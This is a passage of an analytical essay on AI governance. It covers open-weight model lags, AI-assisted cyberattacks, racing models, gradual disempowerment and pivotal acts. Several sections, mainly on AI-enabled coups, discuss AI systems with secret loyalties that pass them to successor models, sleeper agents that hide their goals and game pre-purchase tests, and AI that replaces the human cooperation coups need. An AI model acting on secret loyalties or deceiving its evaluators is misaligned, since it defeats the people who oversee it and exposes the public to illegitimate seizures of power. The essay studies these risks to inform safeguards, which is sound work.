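### Spreading defences instead

If dangerous capabilities are going to spread anyway, the danger depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Disagreement about this balance is central to the dispute over access. In the arithmetic above, defences that stopped 99.9% of attacks would make ten million unvetted users no more dangerous than 10,000 users without any defences. Someone who thinks such defences are achievable has little reason to forbid access. Defences that stopped only half the attacks would barely help, because the chance of a catastrophe that year would still be above 99%.

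Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and the operators of power and water systems are slow to patch old software.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the balance deliberately. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he calls for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and preferring those that work without a central authority. Clean indoor air would slow the spread of any airborne disease, no matter who made it. Software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws would be safer against both human and AI hackers.

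Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent much misuse, because harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email might be honest marketing or an attempt to steal a password. An email filter or a browser warning has a better chance of catching the fraud, and it works whichever model wrote the text. They also regard nonproliferation as brittle, because a society that relies on keeping a capability secret may have no other defence ready if the secret gets out once.

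Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend that society adapt to AI as well as control it. They argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Some of the proposed defences would themselves use AI. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposes training models on normal activity and on attack patterns, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs, to flag anything unusual and help contain it. Toner, who claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity, suggests much more ordinary defences, including teaching infrastructure operators what to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

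Limits on access can hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that safeguards on the leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests when it investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai made a similar case for releasing the model's successor, GLM-5.3, arguing that an open world needs "an open shield". It also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public.

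MIRI replies that defence will often arrive too late or prove infeasible. A defender has to foresee the attack, build the protection and get it to everyone who needs it, while the attacker needs only one gap. Some attacks may have no affordable defence. Toner concedes a good deal of this, writing "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, but would still put the effort into preparing. MIRI sees much the same defect in access controls as in defences, since both begin after the dangerous model exists.

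### How long defenders have

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it possible to measure the buffer's length.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so a defender should probably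 plan around 64 days.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks testing single skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

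These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that uses its unreleased model to look for flaws in widely used software might therefore give defenders more time than the published lag.

Open-weight models already lag the closed frontier without any international ban on open release. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States alone had banned open release, Ergo would not have been released openly, but the overall gap would have been the same, so a ban would have to cover developers in other countries to widen it.

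Developers can also hold back a capability voluntarily. According to Maier, Moonshot says it measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Somebody else might be able to train the skill back in. AISI warns that people with the weights can often easily reverse training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can't withdraw the copies.

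### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Attackers are already using open models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used automated hacking frameworks, meant for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A nonproliferation regime would have to stop both sources of access. Banning open weights would not stop the resellers, who are a problem for safeguards on use.

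The frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run. In AISI's tests, a long attempted attack on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two Chinese open models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro), although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

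Yet the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which is strong evidence for the resilience side when it comes to ordinary cyberattacks. If attackers with capable models still get in through forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, fixing those weaknesses will probably do more good than trying to recover every copy of a model.

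The finding has limits, because organisations that have neglected basic security for years may continue to do so, and preventable attacks can still succeed. The NCSC also knows only about attacks that someone notices and reports. It describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Martin also reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

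A week later the agency published a more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two closed OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to organisations as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. If open models continued to trail closed ones by six to seven months, anyone could download something comparable by about the middle of 2027. That is far from certain, and AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

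### What a few months are worth

A ban that only delays attackers can still reduce harm, because defenders can use the time to prepare. Suppose that a dangerous capability spreads six months after it first appears in a closed model, and that defenders need twelve months to prepare for it. If they start as soon as it appears, they are exposed for six months, and each extra month of delay shortens that period by a month until there is no exposure left. If they wait until attacks begin, they are exposed for all twelve months, and a longer delay only postpones this.

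This is why Toner, despite arguing against nonproliferation, approves of developers keeping their newest models private for a while. Some defenders do use the time. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which officials used frontier AI to search public government code for unknown flaws before attackers could exploit them. On a larger scale, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave that figure in early November. It adds that known flaws had risen by then, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

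Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Browser makers can respond by releasing updates faster. The operator of a water plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown, or replace equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. Six months could be plenty of time for the browser but far too little for the plant, which is a reason to help such operators first.

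Defenders also have to be more careful with AI than attackers do, as the NCSC points out in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). An attacker loses very little if its AI agent crashes somebody's server, but a hospital whose agent crashes the hospital's own server has caused the emergency it was trying to prevent.

The delay helps only defenders who can use the closed models during it. A rule that confined the best models to a few companies and intelligence agencies would waste most of the delay, because hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software would be no better prepared at the end. A better version of an access ban would give defenders the model early and everyone else later. It would need a quick way to distinguish defenders from everyone else, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that present safeguards are not good at this.

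### Why biology may be different

These lags and attack figures don't measure how well people could defend themselves against engineered diseases. AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. The time for preparation may already have started. When Toner wrote in 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

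Vaccines take longer to deploy than software fixes, which a company can send to millions of machines in a day. A vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Deaths from a pandemic are also permanent, whereas a company can often restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack.

Stopping nearly all attacks also leaves a much greater danger when the attacks are engineered pandemics. If good practice stops 99% of a thousand ransomware attacks, ten organisations suffer serious but temporary disruption. If it stops 99 out of a hundred engineered pandemics, one still happens. People who defend computers also learn from a constant stream of mostly survivable attacks, while people who defend against engineered pandemics may get no practice before the first serious one. They couldn't wait for evidence like the NCSC's November finding to learn whether their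 precautions worked.

Defenders have one advantage in biology, because making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while a hacker can act on a model's advice with only a computer. Governments can therefore restrict access at a later step. If every company that sells synthetic DNA had to screen its orders, the rule would still apply after a dangerous model's weights had spread widely. Screening would protect people less well if attackers learned to disguise the sequences they ordered, and hardly at all if they could cheaply make the DNA themselves. Biology would then be much more like Bostrom's world of easy nukes, and the case for keeping the model from attackers would be far stronger.

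## Why do proposals about structural risk forbid concentrated power and races?

Keeping a dangerous model away from attackers leaves it with the company that built it, or with that company's government. Some authors think the main danger comes from these companies and governments. Those who fear concentrated power want to forbid anyone from having sole control of the most capable AI, while those who fear competition want to stop companies and states from racing, and some also want fewer competitors. These bans can conflict because the simplest way to end a race is to merge all the competitors into a single project, which nobody outside may be strong enough to check.

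### Coups without supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. AI that outperformed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could make the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials unnecessary.

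A government under threat of war might buy robots and rush them into service to replace its soldiers. If the developer had trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority, they might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A coup wouldn't require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

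Forethought would forbid any single person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers might each command a small group of machines, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Or a large group of machines might act only on orders that several people had approved, possibly with a court able to veto them. More speculatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human insurrection.

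A plotter outside the chain of command could use AI with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI. The executive tells this AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation does the same to its successors, until one of them designs or runs weapons for the army. Testing the weapons before buying them might be too late, because the AI behind them would already be trying to pass the tests. Researchers have built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though in 2025 this kind of deception was still easy to discover.

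Forethought would require AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI or get around a project's security. It would also bar armies from depending on one supplier. Buying from several contractors isn't enough if they all design their weapons with AI from the same company, so Forethought wants the contractors to use AI from several projects.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army ever uses autonomous weapons. A few people with sole use of superhuman AI could hack state systems, outmanoeuvre every political opponent, or design and build an army of drones with no human workers to raise the alarm. Forethought expects access to narrow between companies, as costs rise and one of them pulls ahead, and also within each company, because AI that can do AI research removes the main reason for giving human researchers access. Its answer is to forbid exclusive access,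 but what it would share depends on the capability:

- Everyone should have AI that is good at strategy and general office work, unless publishing it would cause serious harm.
- People who secure critical systems should get powerful hacking abilities first, under close monitoring, and others should get them later.
- Employees from several teams and outside auditors should have AI that can do AI research. No small group of executives may have a much stronger version.
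- AI for military research should not spread widely, but several government bodies must oversee it, and no private company may pursue it alone.

The military rule depends on what a factory could make, regardless of what its owner says it is for. A factory for general-purpose robots would need oversight if its owner could quickly and discreetly convert it to weapons production.

### When the owner is the danger

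Access rules aimed at outsiders don't restrain a company's chief executive, who has no need to steal the weights or trick the model. Some employees at AI companies already use "helpful-only" versions of their companies' models, which have few safeguards. An executive could demand unmonitored access to one by arguing that monitoring slows down work, and a head of state could do the same by citing national security. Strict security against outsiders may make a coup easier to hide, since fewer people know what the best model can do.

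Safeguards inside the model can still help a little. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a coup no matter who asks, the executive first has to obtain a version that doesn't refuse, and other people can control that step. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission, logging all use, or never training such versions. To make secret loyalties harder to insert, different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so they could tell if anyone had changed them. All of these measures have to work even against the organisation's most senior people, which is unusual because those people normally decide what the security measures are.

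Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but expects them to reduce the risk anyway. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their right to information. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists, who would seize power if they had the chance but wouldn't spend years creating it. This is a good reason to expect fewer attempts, but it is less reassuring about a determined leader with popular support. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, a president replaces officials with loyal AI despite resignations and an outcry in the press.

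Telling AI to follow the law isn't enough either, because people disagree about the law most sharply during a constitutional crisis. If the AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, the writers would have far too much power. If it deferred to a committee, the committee itself could stage a coup. If it relied on its own reading of the text, somebody might find a loophole. Forethought recommends a very large effort to test the rules on strange cases in advance, but doesn't choose between these options.

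Sharing access also has to avoid giving terrorists dangerous abilities. Forethought thinks giving access to a few independent, monitored users is much safer than giving it to only one and, for the most dangerous abilities, also safer than giving it to everyone. Trusted outsiders, such as auditors and members of all the major parties, would get access as good as the chief executive's. They could use the model on the company's servers, so the company wouldn't have to hand out copies of the weights.

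A small group could also come to dominate without a coup. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill points out that one company or country could gain more power than the rest of the world combined by acquiring resources in the solar system. He wants countries to agree on a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes this clearly illegal. He would also restrict uses of AI that assist coups and use export controls to slow down autocracies, though these controls would do nothing to prevent a coup in the exporting country.

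Another of MacAskill's proposals would stop a new institution from becoming permanent by default. For example, the rules of an international project to build superintelligence would expire unless its members renewed them. This follows the model of Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join, and definitive agreements took effect about nine years later.

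### A model of a race

A race can end in disaster even if none of the competitors wants to rule anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain why with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
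- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

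Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because a successful AI is worth *e* more to the team that built it, and the AI succeeds with probability *s*. So the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

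*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

Suppose µ = 2 and *e* = 1. With two teams, *s* = 1 and there is no risk. With five teams, *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five teams is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter, but the advantage of cutting corners is as large as before.

Knowledge can make things worse too. With the same values of µ and *e*, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

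| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When all the capabilities are public, the important number is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To win, the runner-up has to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. The runner-up stops finding this worthwhile only once the leader has lowered its safety to Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 can choose complete safety.

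Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Making all capabilities public can also be safer than having each team know only its own, if µ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability, 67% when all capabilities are public, and 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own.

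### What should a ban on racing prohibit?

Nobody knows the real values of µ or *e* for companies such as OpenAI and Google, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for working out what a ban should apply to.

The best-supported ban is on neglecting safety to get ahead. If all five teams in the example had to take full precautions, the most capable team would still win, so no team's chance of winning would change. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2, because the winner's AI would no longer fail. The teams would have good reason to agree to this, but also to cheat. Starting from full safety, a team that secretly reduced its precautions slightly would gain two and a half times as much as it lost. A promise alone would probably not hold, so the ban needs enforcement.

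Reducing enmity would lower the risk without any ban. If enmity (*e*) fell from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five ignorant teams would fall from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also favour encouraging teams to merge, which reduces the risk in most cases in their model. A government could force teams to merge, for instance by forbidding all frontier development outside one national project.

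Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development in a single project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. This conflicts with the racing model because the model counts a safe AI as a success even if the winner then uses it to overthrow the government. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a single American AI project replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it build a secret loyalty into every later system. No outside organisation can detect this, because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The army deploys the systems, and they eventually surround the White House.

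A project with competitors would be easier to check, because other companies could examine its models with AI of similar ability. It would also have a commercial reason to share its best models. But Forethought accepts that merging projects could ease the race and make theft harder. If a government centralised development, Forethought would want legislators and courts to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to its models. How many competitors to allow therefore depends on whether a careless race or a successful coup seems more likely, and the racing model can't be used to compare those likelihoods.

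The advice on secrecy also seems to conflict. Forethought wants AI companies to disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping such knowledge secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The conflict is smaller if an inspector can check a company's precautions, and a legislator can learn how capable its models are, without either telling the company's rivals. In practice some of this information would leak. Plan A accepts that and relies on openness about research, so that neither country has to guess how far the other has got. Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out what frightened states might do when they are unsure of a rival's progress, such as sabotaging a project that turns out to be years behind.

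### Harm without a culprit

Cutting safety tests is a definite act, so a law can forbid it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which such an act is much harder to find. Companies start using software that does managers' work well, and competitors who don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and replace their staff with machines while paying generous retirement packages. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that they have harmed consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' aims have drifted from human welfare, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

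Critch then retells the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with their customers. In one version governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the strict countries have to follow or fall behind. The story always ends the same way, and Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because the outcome depends very little on who takes which step. Similarly, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to keep one person away. Shutting down one company in the story would achieve little, because another would take over its business.

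*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more generally that economies and governments serve people fairly well today mainly because they need people to function. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending around 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

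If AI did most of the work, people might keep the right to vote but lose much of the power that makes governments respect that right. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, through lawful and probably sensible choices such as a company replacing its accountants, a ministry using AI to draft laws or a lonely person preferring an AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing the profits of AI to give everybody an income could shift the problem elsewhere, because citizens would depend on the state for money at a time when it no longer depended on them.

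The risk taxonomy *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It concludes that much of the response has to come downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could forbid AI systems from owning certain assets or taking part in certain markets, and require human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. And if only some countries adopted the rules, the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

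Most of the other proposals in "Gradual Disempowerment" are not bans. The paper wants governments and researchers to measure the loss of human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. It would strengthen people's position with faster democratic processes and with AI delegates that represent individuals' interests. For the long term, it calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

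Critch thinks making each AI system care about human survival is worthwhile, but doubts that it is enough. Somebody also has to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and create ways for companies and states to cooperate more. How much pressure is tolerable remains an open question. In a comment, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, recommends looking at market structure, including monopolies, unions and the regulator's independence, before looking at what any particular company does. A competition authority could use that advice more easily than a prosecutor could.

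### Is there a mechanism?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave the social side of their scenario too vague. In it, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and that their attitudes can change suddenly. The paper compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it is failing. Jedlička also warns that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the AI exists.

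Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. This explains how resistance might fail, but not why failure would be likely. If Jedlička is right about the chances of resistance, the stopgaps also look more promising, because an angry public might keep a costly rule in force for a long time.

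Critch's story has a different gap, because it isn't obvious why the companies stop serving their owners. An AI chief executive that did what the shareholders wanted would presumably warn them that the oxygen was running out. One that didn't do what they wanted would be misaligned, and the remedies of people like Scher and colleagues would apply. For the story to be about competition, the owners have to lose control even though their AIs obey them. Perhaps every board would like its AI to consult it, but consultation is slow and rivals have stopped doing it, so each board tells its AI to go ahead without asking.

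Whether this is plausible depends heavily on how much keeping people involved slows a company's growth. Suppose a company that never consults anyone grows by 50% a year. If an equally large competitor that looked after its owners grew by 49%, it would still be about seven-eighths as large after twenty years, and its owners could easily stay in charge. If waiting for human decisions cut its growth to 25%, it would be less than 3% as large. A law requiring human control would be easy to obey in the first case, but companies might not need it. In the second case it could be essential, but every company and country would have a strong reason to break it.

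## When does a rival's AI project become the forbidden thing?

A rule that every competitor wants to break can still hold if one of them is strong enough to enforce it on the rest. Some authors expect the first project to build superintelligence to become that strong. They think it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor can effectively challenge it. On this unipolar assumption, one uncontrolled project anywhere can decide the outcome for everybody, however careful the others are, so a rival's project is dangerous because it might finish first. Whether one's own project is just as dangerous depends on whether anyone can align the result.

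### A lead that nobody can challenge

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), illustrates this kind of advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

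Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a country two or three years ahead in AI would be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons, as the coalition was in the Gulf War. But a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress, which is rarely enough to decide a war. For three months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be a hundred times the usual speed. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because in those months AI might advance from roughly human level to being able to disable an opponent's forces by hacking.

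The speed of the intelligence explosion matters because present leads may be short. Raschka measured a lead of about three months over the best Chinese open-weight model. With a lead like that, the unipolar assumption holds only if the explosion is very fast.

A lead in AI also has to overcome nuclear weapons, which normally let a country deter an opponent with better technology. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would do this by locating submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones, and building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Barnett and Scher are less sure, and list a failure to break nuclear deterrence among the ways an American project could fall short of its goals. The project might also run out of computing power, or automated research might yield too little to sustain progress. In any of these cases, several powers could keep one another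 in check even if one of them had the best AI.

### Getting there before a rival

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies have to win. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that a government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading companies will merge into it more or less voluntarily. The idea has had some official support. In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

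Barnett and Scher call this kind of plan the US National Project. It would absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones, so rivals would be forbidden to catch up during the race. The government would restrict exports of chips and guard model weights and research secrets. Domestic competitors might also have to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might monopolise the necessary computing power using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Such a monopoly would effectively ban frontier training outside the project, though it is disputed whether the Act could be used this way.

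After a victory, the ban would broaden. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce a nonproliferation regime, stop countries such as Russia and North Korea from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage, and shut down rogue systems from other people's careless projects.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a related strategy in a 2024 essay. Barnett and Scher read the essay as proposing that the United States use a strong military lead to make other countries join agreements on AI. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "crush China". He thinks it is against American security interests, whatever one's views on ethics or geopolitics.

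In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei fears conquest by an autocracy. He imagines a data centre containing a country's worth of AI geniuses. If one country's military controlled it and nobody else had anything similar, the other countries would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. This is a good reason not to let a dictatorship build one first. But other countries would be just as helpless if the military were American, and they would have to rely on American restraint.

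An agreement to stop would avoid this, but neither author has much faith in one. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, though he thinks it might be possible on bioweapons because even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks. Aschenbrenner argues from the history of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons and could still have retaliated if the other had cheated and built some more. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a cheater with a handful of bombs could threaten everybody. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, an agreement to pause looks unstable for the same reason. This is a serious objection to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would leave the chips in existence.

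Aschenbrenner also argues that racing is the safer course. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control, and still be eighteen months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would fall behind if it paused that long. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model supports this, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions without losing the race. But the plan has to produce such a lead, and it could easily narrow the lead instead. Barnett and Scher expect an openly declared project to alarm other countries, and it could spur China to race harder or threaten sabotage.

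Aschenbrenner hopes the United States can avoid a desperate attack by offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on proliferation and common safety rules. The offer is weak because China couldn't make the Americans keep their promise, since by then they would have an advantage that nobody could challenge.

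### One act to stop everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, drew a more drastic conclusion from the danger of misalignment in 2022. He argued that even if one careful project builds an AGI that does what its makers intend, another project close behind it will build a misaligned system within months or a few years. The careful project hasn't saved anybody unless it uses its AGI to stop the others. Yudkowsky calls a step large enough to do this a pivotal act.

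Yudkowsky's standard example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant it to show roughly how much power the act would take. A weaker use of AI, such as improving public debate, might do some good but wouldn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. But an AI that could destroy every GPU would itself be dangerous, so its makers would need to have already solved much of the alignment problem.

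On this view every other project is forbidden, including those of friendly democracies. The owner's values matter much less than they do to Aschenbrenner.

Andrew Critch, whose story of runaway companies appeared in the previous section, objects to planning such an act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he agrees that humanity may need a very large change of course, but doesn't want one institution to make it alone. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone's GPUs, its competitors have good reason to fear that it will destroy the world by mistake. They become more desperate to finish first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. This harm begins years before anyone has an AGI, even if the act never takes place.

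The plan is also risky for the laboratory, which has to recruit people willing to violate property laws and national borders for what they consider the greater good. One of them might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the laboratory.

The reply is that all of this is still better than extinction. If a competitor would end the world unless stopped, a plan that might stop it is better than one that keeps everybody friendly, even if the plan provokes competitors. Critch answers that several states and companies could stop the competitor together. Critch imagines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware running rogue AI. One group might design the devices, and others might install them in their own countries. Because no single group would be changing the whole world at once, everyone would have less reason to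 panic.

In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky argued that the plan sounds gentler only because it is vague, and that it is just as frightening once somebody fills in the details. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, decide when to fire the devices, and deal with countries that refuse.

Yudkowsky is right that worldwide enforcement involves coercion no matter how many institutions carry it out. But Critch mainly objects to how the plan affects competitors beforehand, and that depends heavily on the number of institutions. A company that knows the rules and has a government to represent it has less reason to rush than one that expects a rival to destroy its hardware without warning. The main difficulty is getting governments to act. They have never jointly banned research that makes pathogens more dangerous, although that danger is much easier to understand and the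 research is less lucrative.

### A race that nobody wins

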